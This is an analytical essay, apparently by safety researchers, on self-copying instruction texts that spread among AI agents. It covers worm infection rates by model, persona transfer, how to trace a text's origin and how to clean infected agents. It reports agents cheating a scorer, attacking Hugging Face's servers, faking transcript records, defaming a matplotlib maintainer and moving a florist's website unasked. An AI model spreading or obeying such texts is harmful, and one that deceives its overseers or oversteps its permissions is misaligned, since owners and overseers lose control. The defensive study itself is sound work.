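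The question invited different answers, and these are single excerpts, so two runs on the same model might have differed just as much. But they show that a label such as "AI welfare" only loosely describes what a host will do. One host might look for access to a model's internals, another would keep records, and the third might resist an owner who wanted to clear its files.

Lopez tried something similar in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* with a message that a chatbot persona had written for other AIs, almost entirely in emojis and symbols. She gave it to five models and told them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5 took it to mean that the mind and heart shouldn't be chained, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took it as a warning that they mustn't become chains on the soul. Claude Haiku 3.5 read it as a journey of transformation and escape from restrictive systems. Kimi K2 produced practical advice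 about protecting human imagination, such as writing down insights quickly and taking careful minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 denied that the message meant anything. Lopez concluded that something was getting across, but with rather poor fidelity.

A message in symbols is an extreme case, and plain English should lose much less meaning. The account name in the investigator's page needs little interpretation. Each model has to fill in much more from its training when the text is vaguer, such as about who counts as a friend of the network or when a payment is urgent.

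### Keeping the text without acting on it

A host can keep the text, carry it out and pass it on, or do only some of these. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures in *AgentWorm*. They ran 450 trials on each of five models, all with unmodified OpenClaw. After each attempt they checked whether the host had saved the text in its configuration file, whether it had really carried out the requested act after a restart, and whether it included the text in its reply to a routine message.

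| Host model | Saved the text | Carried out the act | Passed the text on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi K2.5 saved the text about as often as GLM-5 and Nemotron did, but about a quarter of the hosts that saved it never carried out the act, compared with 5% to 8% on the other four models. In at least 7% of Kimi trials, a host passed the text on without carrying out the act. Zhang and colleagues call such hosts "asymptomatic carriers". An investigator could find them by searching for the text but not by tracing money.

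A host model can fail to act on the goal without having lost it. Kimi often blocked the command at the last step, so it may have been on course to comply until the command's effect was clear. When MiniMax and DeepSeek failed, it was usually because the framework couldn't process their output, and they seldom refused. The next version of either model could fix this lack of skill without any change to the text, whereas a refusal that comes from training may last longer.

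A model's place in the table also depends on how the text arrives. GLM-5 completed the whole cycle in 90% of trials when the text came with an add-on, but in only 39% when it came from a web page or directly from another agent. With add-ons, four of the five models scored between 87% and 91%, so the choice among those four hardly mattered. Allowing more attempts widened the gap between DeepSeek and GLM-5, from 54% versus 48% on the first attempt to 78% versus 56% after up to three.

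Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depends entirely on the text's route to the host, not on what it tells the host to do. Averages over all five models partly support this, but the results for individual models don't. When another agent sent the text directly, GLM-5 completed the cycle in 62% of trials if the text told it to collect information about its machine, but in only 16% if the text told it to fetch further orders from a website. MiniMax scored 94% and 98% on the same tasks. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain GLM-5's drop. If a lineage's request changes, it could lose most of its hosts running one model but keep nearly all of those running another.

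Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that the weakness comes from how people build agents and has little to do with the model. They cite GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both complied every time, over one hop and over several. This evidence is limited because both are small, older models and the paper gives no number of trials alongside these figures. Sonnet 4.6's refusals also count against the idea that the model makes no difference. The paper also describes a three-hop chain across different agent frameworks. This shows that a text needn't be tailored to one framework, but two frameworks can run the same model, so it isn't evidence that a goal survives a change of model.

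### Moving a persona to another model

The chatbot users Lopez described fairly often carried whole characters between models, and about half of her own attempts with seeds on ChatGPT 5 worked. But she was looking for personas with the right sort of feel. Getting the same persona back is a much higher standard, and getting the same aims is higher still.

*The Artificial Self* is more doubtful. It argues that pasting a conversation into a different model doesn't reliably bring back the same character, so it tries changing the model to suit the persona. The experiment used an "awakened" persona from Reddit, whose prompt tells the model that it exists to become something and not to serve, and trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured that identity without the prompt.

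The persona and a helper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then discussed what a successor should preserve. The helper turned the discussion into a specification, which the two models used to produce 50 new conversations. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on these conversations, meaning they trained it further and changed its weights. They did the same with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another company.

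To measure the effect of training, the researchers removed the prompt and had each model rate seven identities from −2 to +2. The score was the persona's rating minus the average of the other six. Training raised it from −1.08 to +1.38 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.25 to 0.42 for Llama, and each figure comes from just four trials. By this measure, the persona barely transferred to the other company's model.

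A second test made the move look more successful. The original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions, one its own and one from a copy, and had to pick its own. When the copies also had the persona's prompt, it was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, which is close to guessing. When the new GPT-4o didn't have the prompt, the persona was right 98% of the time. So the prompt accounted for most of what the persona could recognise.

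The judge wasn't reliable, though. When tested on an ordinary GPT-4o that had only the prompt, it was wrong 39 times out of 50. It could evidently detect a difference but usually labeled the imitation as genuine. The results also don't include an ordinary Llama given the same prompt, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about an ordinary hop, which doesn't change the new host's weights. A text-only rogue could use this method only with access to a training service, and each retrained model would depend on the company that stored it. The tests also measured how a model describes itself and which answers look familiar, and a persona could pass both while no longer pursuing any of its former goals.

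### Why hidden signals need a shared base model

A trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when the teacher and student had started from the same base model, and generally failed otherwise.

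A short calculation explains the condition. Suppose the love of owls comes from v, a list of small adjustments to the teacher's weights. These adjustments change the teacher's outputs by roughly Jv, where J is a table of how much each output shifts when each weight does. The student starts without v. Training pushes its outputs towards the teacher's, and the first step moves its weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between that step and v is |Jv|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst not at all, even if the outputs are only numbers.

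The argument works only because the student has the same J as the teacher. In a student with a different base model, the corresponding weights have different functions, so imitating the teacher's numbers need not move the student towards a preference for owls.

Subliminal learning in this strict sense can't happen in an ordinary hop, because the hop involves no training. The experiment in which selected tokens shifted other agents' preferences about animals worked through conversation alone. That effect probably has a similar limit, because a model's hidden associations between tokens come from its own training. This is an inference and would need to be tested across model families.

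Readable instructions are less tied to one set of weights than hidden signals are, since companies train their models on much of the same human writing. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some sign of this common ground when they compared the internal pattern behind the recurring style of their texts with the patterns for various characters. The closest matches in both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B included the oracle, the echo and the eldritch. If hosts on three companies' models all send money to one account, the wording is much more likely than a hidden signal to be carrying that goal.

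### When the old model leaves a record

A host can change models without a hop. Its owner may switch to a cheaper service, or a company may replace the model it offers under the same name. The workspace stays in place, so the new model reads the instruction pattern along with notes on what the old model did in response to it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that those notes could matter a great deal, because its trading agents picked up goal drift from other models' records without shared weights or retraining. The amount of drift varied by model family, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently.

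A new model might therefore continue the payments because the logs are full of them, even if it would have refused to follow the page without those logs. Likewise, if the old model had ignored the page for months, the new one might ignore it too because of that history. An agent that receives the pattern in a message usually gets no such history, so payments that survive a change of model within one workspace might not carry over when the pattern spreads to another.

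The investigator can separate the page's effect from that of the logs by starting an isolated copy of a workspace on each of the three companies' models, once with the logs and once without. If payments appear only when the logs are present, they depend on the logs.

### A lineage spread over two models

Mixed host models could make a goal much less likely to survive repeated hops. Suppose, using assumed figures, that a new host keeps the goal with probability 0.95 if it runs on model A and 0.6 if it runs on model B, regardless of which model the previous host ran on. If every hop lands on A, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of hosts still have the goal after five hops. If each hop is equally likely to land on A or B, the average retention per hop is 0.775, and only 28% still have the goal after five.

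That calculation assumes that each host retells the page in its own words. If hosts copy it exactly, the losses don't build up, as long as hosts that ignore the goal still pass the page on.

| Hosts run on | Faithful after five hops, retelling | Faithful after five hops, exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 77% | 95% |
| Model B only | 8% | 60% |
| A or B at random | 28% | 78% |

With retelling, the mixed figure is well below the midpoint between 77% and 8%, because only one chain in 32 avoids model B. At each hop, about 61% of the faithful hosts run on A, so an investigator who sampled only A would overestimate how well the goal has survived.

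When B refuses more often than A, the outbreak grows more slowly, but the goal lasts longer because fewer hosts garble it. Suppose agents meet the pattern equally often on both models, but each contact infects half of the agents on A and only a tenth of those on B. Five out of six new hosts then run on A, average retention rises to 0.89, and 56% of hosts are still faithful after five hops. A model that accepted everything but understood it badly would dilute the goal more.

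The weakest assumption is that only the receiving model matters. A host running on model A may easily follow a summary from another A host and struggle with one from a B host, or the reverse. With two models, the investigator needs four retention figures (A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B), and chains that run on a single model can provide only the first and last. With the investigator's three companies, there are nine figures, and single-model chains would leave six unknown.

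### An experiment with mixed chains

The most informative test would be a short chain in which a host on model A passes a page to a host on model B, which passes it back to a new host on A. A comparison chain would stay on A throughout. The page needs a harmless goal that can be checked by watching what the hosts do, such as sending play money to a test account. In half of the chains, hosts would retell the page in their own words, and in the other half they would copy it exactly.

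With the assumed figures, retelling through B would leave 57% of the final hosts faithful (0.6 × 0.95), compared with 90% in chains that stayed on A. With exact copying, both types of chain would end at 95% because the last host would read the original. Fifty chains of each type would be enough to see the difference, since the margin of error around 57% would be about 14 percentage points. Once each of the four pairs of models has been measured, longer chains could show whether losses keep multiplying, as in the formula, or stop after the first few changes of model.

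The design has to distinguish failure to spread from loss of the goal. If the host on B saves the page but never mentions it, the researchers should deliver the page to the next host themselves and separately record that B's host didn't mention it. They should also have an owner openly give each model the same task. If a model can't send play money when its owner asks, its failure to send it for the pattern reflects a lack of ability rather than a loss of the goal. The tests with a closed account and returned payments would then show whether the host still pursues the result.

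All hosts should use the same framework and starting files. An empty SOUL.md weakened Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance, and Zha and Wang found that agents complied more often with text the framework loaded as a user's message than with text in the system prompt. The researchers should also tune the page equally on both models or on neither, and use several pages, since one might happen to suit A. The judge should be a model that isn't in the chain, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

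The last step is to give each page a B host wrote to fresh hosts on both models. If the host on A starts paying and the one on B doesn't, B kept the goal in its text without pursuing it. If neither pays, B's retelling probably removed the goal. The investigator can run the same test on a small scale with pages from the forty workspaces. Even if an agent has never sent money, another company's model may start making payments as soon as it reads that agent's page.

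## Tracing the origin to a model, a person or both

Tests on the forty hosts can show what the page does on each company's model, but not where the page came from. A person may have written it, or asked a model to write it or improve a draft. It could be a side effect of ordinary instructions somebody gave an agent for another purpose. A model could also have produced it without anyone asking for anything like it.

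The boundary between a side effect and a text nobody asked for is blurry because a model always writes in response to some prompt. One way to judge is by how specific the prompt has to be to produce the text. Text that appears only under one operator's instructions is probably caused mainly by those instructions, while text that appears for thousands of users who wanted different things more likely comes from the model.

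Writing a text and releasing it are also separate acts. A model might write an odd manifesto in a private chat, where the text has no effect until the user posts it for other people's agents to read. The model is then the author and the user is the seeder, so proving that a model wrote the text doesn't rule out that a person released it.

| Origin | What the investigator should find | What could look the same |
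|---|---|---|
| A person writes the text | drafts from before any agent had it, and nothing similar from clean models | a person who copied an agent's text and claims to have written it |
| A person has a model write or improve it | a request in someone's account, perhaps with rejected versions | a request for fiction or a security test whose result got loose |
| An ordinary prompt has an unintended effect | instructions with a normal purpose, and the same result when someone runs them again | innocent-looking instructions that an operator wrote as cover |
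| A model produces it unasked | similar texts from unconnected users, and from clean sessions of the same model | users who all read the same post, or a model trained on earlier copies |

### What the records can show

The natural first step is to find the earliest copy. If the page was in a person's notes a month before any agent had it, that person probably wrote it or got it from whoever did. But the earliest known copy may not be the first. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on one main message board, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Dates can also be wrong, because the version-control program git, for example, lets whoever records a change choose its date. A copy on a mail provider's server is harder to backdate, because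 the suspect doesn't control the server's clock.

When dates don't show which text came first, differences between the copies can help. Suppose ten of the forty pages misspell the account holder's name in the same way. Those ten probably descend from one copy that introduced the mistake, so the first text is more likely to be among the other thirty. But the first text may have contained the mistake, and a host may have corrected it in a copy that then spread widely.

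An edit history can show which session added a sentence to a file and when, but not whose idea the sentence was. It records an edit by the agent whether the owner told the agent by chat to add a line to SOUL.md or the agent added it without being told. Only the chat log can show which happened, and the owner may have deleted it.

Agents can tamper with records as well. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, showed signs that an agent had run one command while the transcript displayed another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer and never mentioned fooling human investigators in the reasoning METR saw, but a false record misleads both. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped them.

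A host's account of where it got a text may be worthless. The cryptocurrency advertisement, one of the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, included the claim that readers who didn't remember writing it had lost their memory. One host accordingly told the next agent that it had left the file for itself, as part of an experiment in building a tradition among agents. In fact the text came from the researchers' automated search.

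A company can test whether a pattern came at least partly from its model by running new sessions that have never contained the pattern and seeing whether it reappears. This requires the version of the model that was running at the time. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR couldn't query it. The test also works best on a model whose training ended before the first text containing the pattern became public, since a later model may be repeating what it read. Some of the chatbot users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* posted manifestos explicitly to get them into the training data of the next generation of models.

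### Spiral personas

Lopez called the chatbot characters in that study Spiral Personas, after their favourite symbol. She found them by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this without AI help, in case the problem was bad enough that an assistant might sabotage the research.

Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o the previous May. A few cases appeared early in the year, and then the number jumped at the start of April. She suspects an update of March 27, because two common explanations involve changes made after the jump. Many people blamed an April 28 update that made the model flatter its users. Users themselves often credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but it arrived on April 10, shortly after the jump. The phenomenon subsided noticeably in August, when OpenAI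 temporarily retired GPT-4o.

She concludes from this that GPT-4o is more or less the only model that produces Spiral Personas "out of nowhere". Most models will play one if a user tries to get them to. But she could find no direct report of another model having awakened that came from someone who hadn't used ChatGPT before, though she did find one man who seemed to have used only DeepSeek.

The timing is the best evidence for her claim, since the model changed in one week and mystically inclined users didn't all change that fast. Contagion can also cause a sudden rise, because a popular post may reach thousands of people in a day. But it doesn't explain why many users were upset to find other people posting what they took to be their own discoveries. They evidently believed they had arrived at these ideas alone with their chatbots, though some may have read a post and forgotten it.

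The number of cases on GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because so many people used it. Lopez cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries. At that share, it would have topped most lists of strange chatbot behaviour even if every model were equally prone to it. In many cases, she also had to infer from circumstances which version of ChatGPT a person had been using.

Her figures do show how a very rare tendency could cause a visible movement. She estimates that people started about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April 1 and August 7, 2025. If one chat in a million had produced such a persona without being asked, there would have been 15,800 cases. A tester would need about three million clean chats to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A few hundred tests that produced no such persona would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model was responsible.

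People then did much of the spreading. They posted seeds that they and their chatbots had designed and tested for the purpose, set up forums and websites, and shared guides to preserving a persona. In the few full transcripts that Lopez located, the user had often begun with a seed that somebody had deliberately posted online, even if the first such persona had appeared without anyone asking for it.

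One commenter on her post described a case where the two were hard to separate. He had been passing transcripts between several models and told the AI to condense itself into a short text because full transcripts took up too much space. He says that when he pasted the text into new chats, the same persona appeared on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. A model wrote the text at his request, but the character in it had developed over weeks of conversation. His own report is the only evidence for this, and he says he was in an altered mental state at the time.

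The themes are older than the 2025 cases. Another commenter had recorded similar talk of voids, webs and recursion in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, including a passage from Llama 2 in September 2023. Others pointed to Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, and to a collaborative horror-fiction website that was probably in the models' training data. Lopez accepts that there were precursors and claims only that the life cycle of persona and user was new. If the commenters are right, GPT-4o was recombining material that people and earlier models had written.

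How much a seed contributes to the persona also matters. One commenter compared seeds to prions, which trigger a misfolding that other proteins were already capable of and pass on hardly any information. Giving a model several seeds with the same tone but different content could test this comparison. If the same persona appears each time, the seed is mostly a trigger, and finding its author will reveal little about why the persona behaves as it does. If the persona changes with the content, the author matters more.

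### Moltbook

An agent's account on a social network is poor evidence that an agent wrote the posts. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. Shambaugh says it is unclear whether these people typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to post. An investigator would need to know which, because a typed post may not involve an agent at all, whereas an agent that was told what to post may have saved the text in its files and could repeat it.

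The 54% figure covers the whole site, and the share could be quite different for a particular type of post. People who wanted attention had a reason to fake the most alarming posts, such as calls for agents to free themselves, so these may be human more often than the average post. This is a guess about motives that the 54% figure doesn't confirm.

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined real activity on Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. They found several attempts to spread self-propagating ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. This is consistent with their experiment on an imitation of the site, where they couldn't get a purely persuasive text to spread. But public posts don't show what agents saved in their files, so an idea could have persisted there without being reposted much.

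Many similar posts wouldn't prove that a pattern was spreading either. The researchers point out that any post on such a site can reach any agent, so someone who wants to push a goal may find it easier to flood the site with automated posts than to write a text that gets agents to copy it. Forty identical posts might come from one person with forty accounts. To show that agents were passing the text on, an investigator would have to find that each agent had read an earlier copy before posting its own.

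### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh's own case shows how much depends on what an operator says. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note named after Shambaugh's first post about the affair.

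The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator says the agent was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking first. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. The published statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", which are probably missing a "not".

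The agent ran on OpenClaw. Its SOUL.md file described it as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground and support free speech, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If the file led to the attack, the attack was an unintended effect of an ordinary prompt.

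Nobody has shown who wrote all of the agent's SOUL.md. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person, and others read like a model's prose. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to revise the file and tell its user about any change. The operator couldn't say when the lines about standing its ground and free speech were added, but said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Those lines might have come from the operator, from the agent's own edits or indirectly from other agents' posts. An edit history could have narrowed this down.

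Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it and pretended to be an AI. He favours the first explanation partly because activity continued for 59 hours without a break, and because long back-to-back posts contained obvious invented facts and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. This is good evidence that a machine did the writing but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, since a one-line request from the operator would have left the same public trace. He also doubts that the operator directed the post because the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. But the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared, and one reader thought the tone was so unlike the agent's other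 writing that a person must have been steering it.

Rerunning the agent would help more than further argument. Someone could give the published SOUL.md to fresh agents, have strangers reject their code, and count how many retaliate. If even one in twenty did, the operator's account would be quite believable. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent did. A tester would therefore have to guess which model wrote the post, or try them all.

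Money would be a poor guide to the origin. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, which would give a hoaxer a motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were probably responsible. Similarly, the owner of the account in the forty pages may have released the first text, or may just have put their own account number into a copy that was already spreading.

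The matplotlib agent is a useful case for judging a first text, because a single file in plain English may have been enough to start its behaviour, and the file's history was already unclear within weeks. The agent didn't set off an outbreak, and nothing suggests that its file copied itself to other agents.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is much better documented. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR traces the plan to a combination of circumstances that nobody seems to have intended.

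On July 8, OpenAI started tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into programs through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and the agents were warned in their instructions that any other approach would fail. Many of the agents given an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents' activity in Artifactory, the shared store from which they installed software, and one of them began leaving messages there in the names of directories.

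More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. They soon worked out how to calculate the answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the intended method. Although OpenAI hadn't included that check, the agents spent days trying to get around it, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

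The messages clearly made a difference. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. The agents kept writing new messages to solve a problem that most of them already had, and no page told its readers to reproduce it, so this was not a self-copying text spreading between models. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. If someone else's mail-sorting agent had read the board, it would have had no flag to capture and little reason to care about the scorer.

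The impossible tasks explain only part of the agents' behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something, after their peers had pressured them to volunteer. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer. Still, METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. According to a reader of Newport's article, OpenAI's explanation is that the research model had learned to use an internal tool to talk to other agents, and used Artifactory instead when that tool was missing.

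The same reader quoted OpenAI's account of how the habit began. On May 8, an agent in a training run couldn't open the links it needed for a spreadsheet, tried to reach the internet and accidentally left a file in Artifactory. On May 12, another agent that needed a protein database deliberately left a note there asking whether anyone had the file. If this is accurate, the earliest known message was a request for help with ordinary work, two months before the attack.

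How training contributed is less certain, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that subject and OpenAI redacted some details about the research model's training. The 95% share doesn't show that this model was more inclined to attack than Sol, since the share also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. Separating the effects of the task and the training would take four groups of agents, with the research model and a version without the collaboration training each attempting both solvable and impossible tasks. If boards appeared only among collaboration-trained agents with impossible tasks, both the training and the impossible task would be necessary.

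METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, one commenter objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted access like that of an air-crash investigator. Another asked for the name of an agent that had recognised the plan as malicious and refused to take part, so that people could honour it.

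Even the evidence METR obtained calls for some caution. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on Sol had joined the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

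### Why style is weak evidence

A page about resonance, flames and awakening minds may look as if only a model could have written it. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied whether such themes came from the model that wrote their texts or from the search that selected the most infectious ones. They had Kimi K2.5 write ten new texts for each of their beliefs and actions, used Claude to check which themes appeared, and compared these texts with evolved ones, which had done well in the search. They also repeated this with a reworded request that left out hints such as the name SOUL.md and the fact that agents lose their context.

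| Theme | New texts, original request | New texts, reworded request | Evolved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| Fake technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so the researchers attribute them largely to the model's habits. Suppose an investigator thinks a page is equally likely to be new or evolved. Finding the consciousness theme raises the chance that it is evolved only from 50% to 51% (0.99 divided by 0.99 + 0.96), while finding resonance language lowers it to 43%. Talk of convergence is more informative and lowers it to 22%, though only for texts from this model and these requests.

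The investigator can't use these figures to tell whether a page originated with a person or a model, because a model wrote every text in the table at a person's request. To judge whether a person wrote the page, she would need to know how often people use the same themes when they write such pages themselves, which the study doesn't measure. The study also has no texts that models wrote unasked, which she would need to judge whether the page was one of them.

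A few changes to the person's request nearly halved the consciousness theme and doubled the fake technical language, so a page's style can depend as much on the request as on the model. Style also doesn't identify the model very well, because the researchers found similar themes with most of the other models they tried, with Llama 3.3 the notable exception. The Claude models refused to write such texts at all, which is some evidence that they didn't write a given page on request, but doesn't show what they might produce unasked.

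Copying makes the origin harder to trace, because after several hosts have retold a page, its style may come from them rather than from whoever wrote the first version. A person can also imitate a chatbot, or ask one to polish a draft. Small typographic details are sometimes more useful than themes. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggested that the operator had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. But anyone who knows about such clues can easily fake them.

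### When origin still matters

Shambaugh doubts that the exact origin of the attack on him matters much to anyone except safety researchers. Whether an operator directed the agent or it began harassing him on its own, he argues, such attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace. He adds that if an agent can start behaving this way by chance after editing itself, someone could easily make one do so on purpose.

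The argument is stronger for a pattern that has already spread. An owner cleans an infected workspace the same way no matter who wrote the first text, and the hosts may have changed the text so much that its author would hardly recognise it. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents carry a pattern, most of them have to be reset at about the same time, or those still infected will reinfect the others. This is true whether the text came from a criminal or a confused chatbot. In the first days of an outbreak, looking for copies may be more useful than looking for the author.

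After the cleanup, though, the origin largely determines whether there will be another outbreak. Suppose a model writes a working pattern without being asked in one session out of ten million, and its company serves 100 million sessions a day. The model will write about ten new patterns a day, and deleting the forty pages won't prevent this. Most may never reach another agent, but only a change to the model or its safeguards would reduce the number it writes.

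If a person seeded the text, changing the model may stop one version but leave that person free to write another. Someone who watched the first release would also know which copies had spread and which had failed. The researchers' automated search relied on the same information, and a patient person could do the same search by hand.

An ordinary prompt can cause trouble again wherever people reuse it. Other laboratories that run ExploitGym unchanged will give their agents many of the same impossible tasks. Researchers told METR that the models involved in the July attack had been improvising message boards since at least May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also done this. Deleting one board would therefore not have removed the cause.

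A second outbreak may also show what caused the first. If the new pages share unusual sentences with the old ones, somebody probably missed a copy or the seeder has returned. If they contain the same aim in unrelated words, and appear among agents that had no contact with the first forty, the model or a widely used prompt is the more likely cause. The investigator should then check whether the model's training data included news reports or archived copies of the first outbreak, which could have taught it the pattern.

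## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

An investigator usually has to start removing a pattern before she knows everything about it, so she needs to know which questions can wait. The following case is invented, like the forty agents, but it is small enough that we can follow every host.

A florist finds that her agent has moved her shop's website to an unfamiliar hosting company and cancelled the old server. She lost a week of orders as a result. The agent's SOUL.md contains a page she didn't write, with instructions for agents to move their owners' websites to that company and pass the page on. Her agent got the page from a baker's agent. An investigator finds twelve infected agents, each with a different owner, running on models from three companies, A, B and C.

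Nine of the hosts, on models A and B, have identical text. The other three, all on model C, have a paraphrase that praises reliable hosting and mentions the company only as an example. The investigator asks an isolated copy of each host where a small shop should keep its website. Eight of the nine with the identical text recommend the company and offer to arrange the move. The ninth doesn't, and neither do the three with the paraphrase. The earliest copy of the text is in the workspace of a web designer's agent, and the designer denies writing it.

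### Four verdicts

| Question | Verdict | Does the evidence settle it? | A new fact that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the agent? | Each of the twelve hosts, acting separately | Yes | Logs show the hosts dividing up work on a shared message board |
| Does it have goals? | The page has none, but eight hosts probably do | Only for the page | The eight hosts keep trying to move websites after learning that the company has closed |
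| Is it one lineage with one goal? | One lineage, but the paraphrase has lost the goal | Only the common descent | A new host on model A reads the paraphrase and starts moving websites |
| Who began it? | Nobody has shown that the designer did | No | A mail provider's server holds a draft by the designer from before his agent first ran |

The first verdict depends on the message logs, in which hosts pass the page on but never discuss who should do what. The investigator still treats the lineage as the thing to eradicate, because any surviving copy could restart it.

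The second is less certain because a recommendation is only something a host says. The florist's agent did act, but it made only one move, which it could have carried out on instruction. Whether the host was following an instruction or working towards the goal affects how widely the investigator has to search, because a host that was working towards the goal may have saved the page in places where nobody told it to.

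Nine identical pages must have a common source, but that doesn't prove that agents passed them to each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that seven accounts, posting at equal rates, had produced most of the posts in what looked like an outbreak on Moltbook. A post there had asked agents to write in a particular forum and add the same invitation to everything they posted afterwards. When the seven accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. In the invented case, the logs show that all but the designer's agent received the page from another of the twelve.

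We can tell the paraphrase belongs to the same lineage because it repeats a wrong digit in a discount code. A similar style would have been much weaker evidence. All three hosts with the paraphrase lack the goal, and this is probably not chance. If the wording made no difference and four of the twelve hosts lacked the goal at random, all three would be among those four only about 2% of the time (4 of the 220 possible groups of three). But these three hosts also all run model C, so the cause could be either the paraphrase or the model.

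The designer's denial is weak evidence. If the investigator thinks it equally likely that the designer did or didn't write the page, and that 95% of guilty people and all innocent people would deny it, the denial lowers the chance that he wrote it from 50% to 49%. The early date is stronger evidence, but his agent could have picked up the page from a thirteenth host that nobody has found.

### Resetting the hosts together

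The cleanup can start before the open questions are answered. The investigator first copies all the workspaces and logs, because cleaning them would destroy evidence about the origin. The owners then stop their agents before deleting anything, because an open session has the page in its context and a running host could write it back into a file.

Deleting text is the right remedy if the hosts are separate and the investigator has found every copy. She also has to delete the paraphrases, since hosts still pass them on and another model might act on the company's name. If the hosts turned out to share a message board, she would also have to close the board.

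Cleaning the agents one by one may fail because those still infected can reinfect the rest. Suppose the twelve agents deal only with each other. Each day, every infected agent contacts another at random and, if that one is clean, has a 50% chance of infecting it. If the owners clean one agent a day, the number infected settles, on average, between ten and eleven. Cleaning two a day works but takes about 18 days, instead of the six it would take without reinfection. If all twelve owners reset their agents on the same morning, no infected agent is left to reinfect the others.

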